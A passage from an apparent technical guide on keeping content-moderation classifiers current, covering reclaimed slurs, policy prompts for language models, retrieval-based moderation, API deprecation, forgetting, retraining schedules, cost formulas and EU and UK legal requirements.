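Chance and Chang then added definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use. F1 for finding reclaimed posts rose by between 0.11 and 0.27 for four systems, including GPT-4o and Gemma 2, but fell for Llama 3 and WildChat. The models' explanations began to repeat the definitions' wording regardless of the label assigned, so a fluent explanation was not evidence that a model had understood the post.

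ShieldGemma had one of the largest gains, with F1 rising from 0.45 to 0.64 when its policy stated that reclaimed language was allowed. Its average violation score fell by 0.13 for reclaimed posts and by 0.06 for derogatory ones. Chance and Chang conclude that F1 rose because scores fell for both groups, not because the model told them apart better, and that the amendment raised the risk of missing real insults. An operator who adds a definition should check for both missed insults and wrongly flagged reclaimed posts.

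The community members had to assume that each writer belonged to the targeted group, which the text alone often doesn't reveal, so some disagreement was inevitable. The models were also old by late 2026, and the slurs were familiar. The study shows that definitions don't replace information about the speaker, but it doesn't show how well definitions would work for a new insult with one clear meaning.

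### Adding past decisions

Majumdar and colleagues also gave the models past moderation decisions as examples instead of the policy. With the best method of choosing examples, Gemini 3.5 had an F1 of 0.59 on random posts, practically the same as its 0.60 with the full policy. The longer prompts roughly tripled the cost and time for commercial models and made open-weight models more than six times slower.

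With the full policy, the commercial models cost about $49 to $63 for the 4,000 posts. At that rate, the invented service would pay $1,200 to $1,600 a day to check its 100,000 daily posts, or roughly $3,700 to $4,700 with examples added. The posts included images, so a text-only service should pay less. The service could also save money by sending only doubtful posts to the language model, but an insult that the first classifier labels harmless with high confidence would then never reach the language model.

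*Case as Judge* describes a cheaper way to use past decisions. For each post, the software retrieves the 16 most similar cases from a library of 40,000 and applies the most common label among those that are similar enough. If none are, it sends the post to a person. Since no language model has to evaluate the retrieved cases, moderators can change decisions just by relabelling cases.

The developers tested the system on 50,000 Chinese social network posts about hostility between men and women, including 10,000 whose labels had changed after a policy revision. Under the old and new policies, precision reached 86.8% and recall 90.1% in the best categories. This is good evidence that a system can adapt to new rules without retraining, but the posts stayed the same while the rules changed, so the experiment did not test how the system handles new words.

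The search could fail when a word gains a new sense, because the part of the system that measures similarity doesn't change after training. If it places "the gammon at the next table shouted at the waiter" close to restaurant reviews, it will retrieve 16 harmless cases, and the unanimous vote will be wrong. Adding labelled insults to the library helps only if the search rates them as similar to the post. Somebody must also have noticed and recorded the new usage, so retrieval shortens the delay between discovery and enforcement but doesn't discover new usages.

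### When the service changes instead of the language

Operators who rent a model also risk the provider changing or withdrawing it. Jigsaw's Perspective still works in early December 2026 but closes at the end of the month. Jigsaw stopped accepting new usage requests in February and offers no direct help with migration. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 data sets, so researchers will still be able to compare a replacement with Perspective on those texts, but not on new posts.

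Unannounced updates had already made comparisons over time unreliable. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) took about 99,000 prompts that Perspective had scored before September 2020 and rescored them in February 2023. The number classified as toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676, a drop of 46%, although the paper and later citations give 49%.

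They also rescored the output of 37 language models on a public benchmark that had been running for about six months. The scores of 13 models changed, and 24 models moved in the ranking. One OpenAI model rose from 35th to 23rd place even though its output was the same. Anyone comparing the old and new scores could have concluded that the model had become less toxic.

Replacements can have the same weakness. Hartmann and colleagues point out that OpenAI offers its moderation model under a name ending in "latest", and that the model behind that name may change. Di Bonaventura and colleagues used an earlier service with a similar name, so other researchers may be unable to repeat that part of their test. Editing the prompt of a policy-reading model can also change the results, and Hartmann and colleagues note that people record prompt versions no more carefully than model versions.

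A provider's update may bring a stale service up to date by adding recent language. A fixed open-weight model makes comparisons easier, but its knowledge stays at the original cutoff. With either kind, the operator should save the model's name and version, the date, the full prompt and any retrieved material with each set of test results. The operator should also rescore the fixed test set after every change.

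## Choosing when to refresh and what to change

Once an audit confirms that a classifier has got worse, the operator has to decide what to change and how soon. Retraining is usually the most expensive option, and it can fail if the operator uses the wrong examples.

### Matching the remedy to the cause

| Cause | Remedy | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Violations have become rarer or more common | New threshold | It hides a loss of recall that has another cause |
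| The rules have changed | Relabel the affected old examples | Annotators apply their own standards instead of the new rule |
| New topics or words | New labelled examples | The classifier learns to treat a name as abuse |
| An old word has a new sense | Paired examples of both senses | The classifier flags harmless uses too often |
| People have reclaimed a slur | Relabel or remove old examples | The classifier starts to pass real insults |

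If only prevalence has changed, Bayes' rule gives the new threshold. Write the odds of a score p as p ÷ (1 − p), and let π₀ and π₁ be the old and new prevalence. If the scores were accurate probabilities before, then

new odds = old odds × [π₁ ÷ (1 − π₁)] ÷ [π₀ ÷ (1 − π₀)].

When the prevalence of violations falls from 20% to 10%, a post with a score of 0.80 has a 64% chance of being a violation, down from 80%. An operator who wants to flag only posts with at least an 80% chance must raise the threshold to 0.90. Many classifiers' scores are not accurate probabilities, so the operator should check the result on recent labelled posts. Changing the threshold doesn't change how the classifier ranks posts. If it scores insults that use "gammon" at 0.02, a threshold low enough to catch them would also flag a huge number of harmless posts.

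Loosening a rule can make only old "violation" labels wrong, so those are the ones to check. After a rule is tightened, the ones to check are the old "harmless" labels. In the archive that Justen and colleagues used, that would mean checking up to 16,850 rejected comments after a loosening, but up to 239,323 accepted ones after a tightening. Searching for likely cases makes the larger job manageable but misses posts that don't match the search. Enforcing a written rule calls for what Röttger calls *prescriptive* annotation, which asks all annotators to apply one stated view, rather than *descriptive* annotation, which invites them to give their own.

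A classifier needs new labelled examples to cover a new topic, including harmless posts about the same people and events. Without the harmless posts, it may learn to treat a person's name as a sign of abuse, as classifiers trained on the Waseem tweets did with the names of cooking-show contestants.

Pairs of sentences that use a word in two senses can teach a classifier to tell them apart, but they misrepresent how common each sense is. If half the training examples with "gammon" are insults and only 5% of real uses are, a classifier that is well calibrated to the training data will give an ambiguous post a score of about 0.5 when the true chance is about 5%. The operator can correct this by adding real harmless uses or by giving the insults less weight in training. The pairs used for training must be different from those kept for testing.

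When a slur has been reclaimed, people from the targeted group should relabel the old examples that contain it, and the operator can remove any that these labelers can't judge. Removing every example that contains the slur would be a mistake, because the training data would then lack hostile uses as well as friendly ones.

### Forgetting older abuse

Developers often update a neural network by training the existing model further on new examples. This takes less computation than starting again, but the new training can overwrite what the model learned before, a problem known as *catastrophic forgetting*. The usual protection is *replay*, which mixes some stored old examples into the new training data.

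In *Knowledge-guided Continual Learning for Behavioral Analytics Systems*, Senarath and Purohit (2025) measured forgetting on Civil Comments. They trained BERT on comments about religion, gender, race, sexuality and disability, in that order, and tested it on all five at the end. Forgetting is the average drop from the best accuracy on each subject to the final accuracy.

| Training data at each stage | Final accuracy | Forgetting (points) |
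|---|---:|---:|
| New comments only | 12.9% | 77.3 |
| With 500 stored comments, chosen at random | 64.2% | 17.3 |
| With stored comments and random word swaps | 75.9% | 4.2 |
| With stored comments and word swaps matched to sense | 76.2% | 3.5 |

The swaps replaced words in the comments with synonyms and related terms from Wiktionary. Random swaps worked almost as well as those matched to the word's sense, so most of the gain probably came from more varied examples.

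These figures exaggerate the danger for an ordinary harm classifier. The model had to identify the subject of each comment as well as whether it was toxic, and each stage introduced new labels. After training only on comments about disability, it seems to have used the disability labels for everything, since it would score 12.9% by getting 64.5% of the disability comments right and all the others wrong. A classifier with the same two labels throughout would not fail in this way, though it could still get worse at recognising older insults.

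An earlier experiment had the same limitation. In *Lifelong Learning of Hate Speech Classification on Social Media* (2021), Qian, Wang and colleagues trained small networks to identify which of 42 hate groups had posted a tweet, introducing 15 ideologies one at a time. After the fifth ideology, a model trained without replay scored zero on the first four. After all 15, its average micro F1, which counts every tweet equally, was 6.2%. Replaying up to 1,000 randomly chosen tweets raised this to 15.2%, and a more elaborate method that also stored the model's internal representations of the tweets reached 44.6%. Training on all the ideologies at once gave 38.6%.

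An operator that still has its old examples can avoid most of the problem by retraining on them together with new ones. If privacy rules or storage limits prevent this, it should keep a small set of examples for each kind of abuse and each targeted group. More old data isn't always better, as the Italian team found with AlBERTo, so the operator should compare versions trained with and without the older data.

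### Training on the classifier's own decisions

A live service records which posts its classifier flagged, which gives it many labels with little extra work. Training on these labels can make the classifier's mistakes permanent.

Suppose a forum receives 6,600 violations a month and its classifier catches 85% of them. If the operator treats every unflagged post as harmless, 990 violations enter the next training set with the wrong label. If 200 of those are insults that use "gammon", and the classifier caught no insults of that kind, the set contains 200 such insults labelled harmless and none labelled as violations. Retraining on it will make the classifier more likely to score these insults as harmless. Its recall will also look perfect if the operator measures it with these labels, because the classifier flagged every recorded violation.

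The operator should therefore train only on posts that people have labelled, including some that the classifier passed. Under the safer plan described earlier, annotators read 2,100 unflagged posts in each monthly audit and find about 54 missed violations, or about 320 in six months. The operator should reserve some of these for testing, and can search for similar posts to get more training examples. Posts found by searching are not a fair sample, so they can't be used to measure recall.

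### Whether new text can replace new labels

Unlabelled posts are plentiful, so it would be convenient to keep a model current by training it on them alone. In *TimeLMs*, Loureiro, Barbieri and colleagues (2022) tried this with a language model trained on 90 million tweets, adding 4.2 million new ones every three months. They measured *pseudo-perplexity*, which is lower when a model predicts hidden words better. It rose by almost 10% once a model was a year old, and each quarterly update lowered it by 2% to 4% on that quarter's tweets. The updates caused little forgetting, as the model updated to the end of 2021 predicted tweets from early 2020 slightly better than the early 2020 model did.

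People often cite Loureiro and colleagues first as evidence for quarterly updates, but the researchers chose that interval for "practical and logistical reasons" and did not compare it with others. They also did not test whether the updates helped detect current abuse. On a hate speech benchmark of tweets from 2018 or earlier, the 2021 model scored 55.1, below the 2019 model's 58.1.

New labels helped far more than new unlabelled text in studies that compared them. Luu and colleagues trained GPT-2, an early language model, to identify politicians' parties from their tweets. With labelled tweets from 2015, its F1 on tweets from 2020 was 48.4. First training it on unlabelled tweets from 2020 raised this only to 50.8, while using labelled tweets from 2020 raised it to 78.0. Some of the gain from new labels reflects a change in the balance between the parties. In a task on scientific abstracts,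 extra training on unlabelled papers from the test period raised F1 from 57.2 to 66.8, but papers from 1980–1999 raised it almost as much, to 66.4, so the benefit came mainly from training on scientific text of any date.

Ushio and Camacho-Collados found something similar for models that recognise names. Training on labelled tweets from the test period improved models by 3.5% if they had already been pretrained on text from that period, and by 3.8% if they had not.

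Even new labels can lose their advantage quickly. In Röttger and Pierrehumbert's experiment on political forums, a model trained on labels from the same month as the test comments did about 5% better than one trained on the same number of labels from all 36 months. That advantage shrank to 1.11% on the next month's comments and usually became a disadvantage on more distant months. A deployed classifier always has to judge posts written after its training data, so the 1.11% figure is the relevant one, and it is a good reason to train on a mixture of months. The experiment doesn't show how much a monthly refresh would gain over a yearly one, because the comparison model was also trained on comments from after the test month.

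The same experiment doesn't exist for hate speech. Röttger began one with posts from the social network Gab, but there were only about 167 hateful posts per month, too few for stable results.

All these studies used models that are small and old by the standards of late 2026. A large model that reads a written policy may have less need for labels.

### The cost of waiting

A simple formula shows how often to refresh if a classifier goes stale steadily. Let C be the cost of a refresh and T the number of months between refreshes. Suppose the monthly cost of staleness starts at zero after each refresh and grows by a every month. After t months it is at, so the total over one interval is

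∫₀ᵀ at dt = aT² ÷ 2.

Adding the cost of the refresh and dividing by T gives the average monthly cost:

K(T) = C ÷ T + aT ÷ 2.

Refreshing more often increases the first term and reduces the second. The total is lowest where the derivative, −C ÷ T² + a ÷ 2, is zero, which gives

T = √(2C ÷ a).

With C = $20,000 and a = $1,000, the best interval is √40 months, or about 6.3. The average cost is then about $6,300 a month, half for refreshes and half for staleness.

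The value of *a* depends on how many violations the classifier misses and how much harm they do. On the forum with 6,600 violations a month, a fall in recall of one percentage point means 66 more misses. If the operator values each miss at $15 and recall falls by one point a month, *a* is $990. The $15 figure is largely a moral judgement. The calculation should also leave out any loss that a refresh can't recover, such as the errors that remain when some people use a slur as an insult and others have reclaimed it.

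Measurement adds more uncertainty. Suppose each monthly audit is as precise as a random sample with 250 violations. If the true decline is one point a month, a line fitted through seven audits could give an estimate anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.8 points a month. At $1,000 a point, the best refresh interval could be from 5 to 16 months.

A moderate error in the estimate isn't very expensive. This table shows the effect of refreshing every 6.3 months when the true value of a differs from the estimate, with C fixed at $20,000.

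| True value of a | Best interval | Monthly cost at the best interval | Monthly cost at 6.3 months |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| $250 | 12.6 months | $3,200 | $4,000 |
| $1,000 | 6.3 months | $6,300 | $6,300 |
| $4,000 | 3.2 months | $12,600 | $15,800 |

A fourfold error in *a* raises the total cost by 25%. If all three values were equally likely, the operator should put their average, $1,750, into the formula, which gives an interval of 4.8 months. This is shorter than the interval for the middle estimate because waiting too long is most expensive when decay is fast.

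### Calendars, triggers and sudden events

The formula fails when a classifier gets worse all at once, as one did on German newspaper comments when the pandemic began. Suppose a similar shock lowers the forum's recall by 10 points, which costs $10,000 a month. If the shock comes just after a refresh, waiting for the next scheduled refresh costs about $60,000.

An early refresh costs at most $20,000, because it also lets the operator postpone the scheduled one. If it takes a month to prepare, it will pay for itself when more than three months remain until the scheduled refresh. During the first weeks of an event, extra human review is a better response, because there may not be enough labelled posts about the event to train on, and a short event may be over before the new classifier is ready.

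A classifier can be refreshed on a fixed calendar or when its accuracy falls. *When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) compared these approaches in 3,933 simulated runs with a limited number of retrainings. One policy retrained on a fixed calendar, another when the recent error rate passed a threshold, and another when ADWIN, a statistical drift detector, found a change in the errors. The table shows average accuracy after the drift began, for artificial data and a model that stayed fixed between retrainings.

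| Policy | Sudden drift | Gradual drift | Recurring drift |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Calendar | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| Error threshold | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| ADWIN | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| No retraining | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

Retraining on a fixed schedule clearly worked better than trigger-based retraining for sudden and gradual drift. The triggers did better when the data alternated between two patterns, but that difference could have been due to chance. ADWIN often missed gradual changes. The error-threshold policy usually wasted retrainings before the drift began, and when retraining was quick, it used all the retrainings it was allowed before then.

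The error threshold did poorly largely because of how Dasari set it. The normal error rate was 23.8%, and the policy triggered retraining if the rate over the last 200 predictions passed 27%. With so few predictions, chance alone would push the rate past 27% about one time in seven. When retraining was slow, the policy couldn't start a new round until the last had finished, and its accuracy after sudden drift rose from 49.3% to 71.7%, about as high as the calendar policy's. A trigger with a larger sample and a minimum gap between refreshes might therefore work well.

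Dasari did not test a mix of scheduled and triggered refreshes, and none of the data came from moderation. The simulations supplied the correct label immediately after every prediction. On a separate fraud dataset, where only 3.5% of cases were positive, ADWIN used up its allowance on false alarms in 51 of 54 trial settings. The same could happen on services where violations are rare.

When Dasari let the model learn from each labelled example as it arrived, no retraining policy was meaningfully better than never retraining. Few forums could update a model this way, because they don't have a correct label for every post.

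A trigger should also account for the cost of a refresh. In *When to retrain a machine learning model*, Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025) add the cost of retraining to the cost of errors and forecast both, with a margin for uncertainty, before deciding whether to retrain. On electricity-price data, their method retrained 2.5 times on average when the retraining cost was low and 0.1 times when it was high. The best schedule in hindsight retrained 5.6 and 0 times, respectively. The drift detector ADWIN, at its stricter setting, retrained once on average in both cases because it ignores the cost. Regol and colleagues' method had the lowest combined cost of those tested on six of seven data sets. None of the data sets concerned harmful language.

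For a forum, the most defensible choice is to set a maximum interval between refreshes and use triggers that can bring a refresh forward. Scheduled refreshes address slow decay that is too small for any one audit to detect, and triggers deal with sudden changes. This recommendation is a judgement based on the weaknesses of each policy alone.

### What the law requires

Article 15 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms, other than those run by small companies, to report on their moderation at least once a year. Very large platforms must report every six months. The reports must include indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of automated tools. The Act doesn't set an interval for retraining classifiers.

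Britain's Online Safety Act requires services to keep their assessment of the risk from illegal content up to date, and to make a new one before any significant change to the service's design or operation. It doesn't set a fixed schedule for updates. Replacing a classifier could count as a significant change, so an operator in Britain should check whether each major refresh requires a new assessment.

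### A schedule for a mid-sized forum

The forum in this example gets 100,000 posts a month, of which 6.6% are violations. Its classifier starts with 85% recall and 70% precision. A refresh costs $20,000 and takes a month, and each lost point of recall costs $1,000 a month.

| Step | Rule | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Audit | Label 2,250 posts a month, sampled by score | Sampling arithmetic for the size; judgement for the timing |
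| Scheduled refresh | Every six months at the latest | The cost formula, with invented costs |
| Early refresh | Two samples show recall down by at least 10 points, and more than three months remain | Sampling and cost arithmetic; judgement for the limit |
| Rule change | Relabel affected examples before the new rule takes effect | Judgement |
| Emergency word review | Start within two working days of three independent reports about a word | Judgement |
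| Training data | New human labels from several months, plus old examples of every kind of abuse | Evidence from related tasks |
| Test before release | Compare old and new classifiers for a week on the same posts | Arithmetic for the method; judgement for the length |
| Rollback | Restore the old version if precision falls below 60% in the first week | Sampling arithmetic; judgement for the limit |

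Suppose a refresh goes live on 1 January and a war begins in mid-February. A special sample shows that the classifier catches 60% of violations about the war, which make up a tenth of all violations, so overall recall has fallen by 2.5 points. A new classifier would be ready in mid-March and would save $2,500 a month until July, or about $8,750. That is less than a refresh costs, so the operator sends posts about the war to moderators instead. If the war later accounted for 40% of violations, recall would be down 10 points, and a mid-March refresh would save about $35,000. The operator may still want to act sooner if most of the missed abuse targets one group, because the calculation counts every miss as equally harmful.

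In an emergency word review, moderators read a sample of recent uses and consult speakers. If the word has become an insult that the rules prohibit, the forum sends posts containing it to moderators for the next 30 days instead of deleting them automatically. The rule then lapses unless someone renews it, so that a forgotten word list doesn't also cause outdated decisions.

Before release, the new classifier has to pass tests on recent posts, older kinds of abuse, reclaimed slurs and the reserved sentence pairs. In *Towards a Unified Framework for Adaptable Problematic Content Detection via Continual Learning*, Omrani, Ziabari and colleagues (2023) similarly score a model on each new task immediately after training, then on all the tasks at the end to see whether performance on earlier ones has dropped. Their collection includes HateCheck, whose 3,728 short sentences cover 18 kinds of hateful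 content and 11 kinds of harmless content that resembles it. Scoring each kind separately would show a sharp drop that an average could hide. The sentences date from 2021, so a good result doesn't show that the classifier is up to date.

The old and new classifiers then run side by side for a week, with only the old one taking action. The operator sets the new threshold so that both flag about the same number of posts, because otherwise a lower threshold could be mistaken for a better model. DriftGuard's update also had this problem. Annotators need to label only the posts on which the classifiers disagree, because the others can't change the difference in errors. If the classifiers disagree on 500 of the week's 23,000 posts, and the new one is right on 320 of those and the old one on the other 180, the new one makes 140 fewer errors. Annotators shouldn't know which classifier flagged which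 post.

The operator keeps the old model, threshold and word lists together so it can restore them quickly. In the first week after release, annotators label 200 random flagged posts. If the true precision were still 70%, a result below 60% would be very unlikely. If a rule has changed, restoring the old version would also bring back the old rule, so the forum should send the affected posts to moderators until it has fixed the new classifier.
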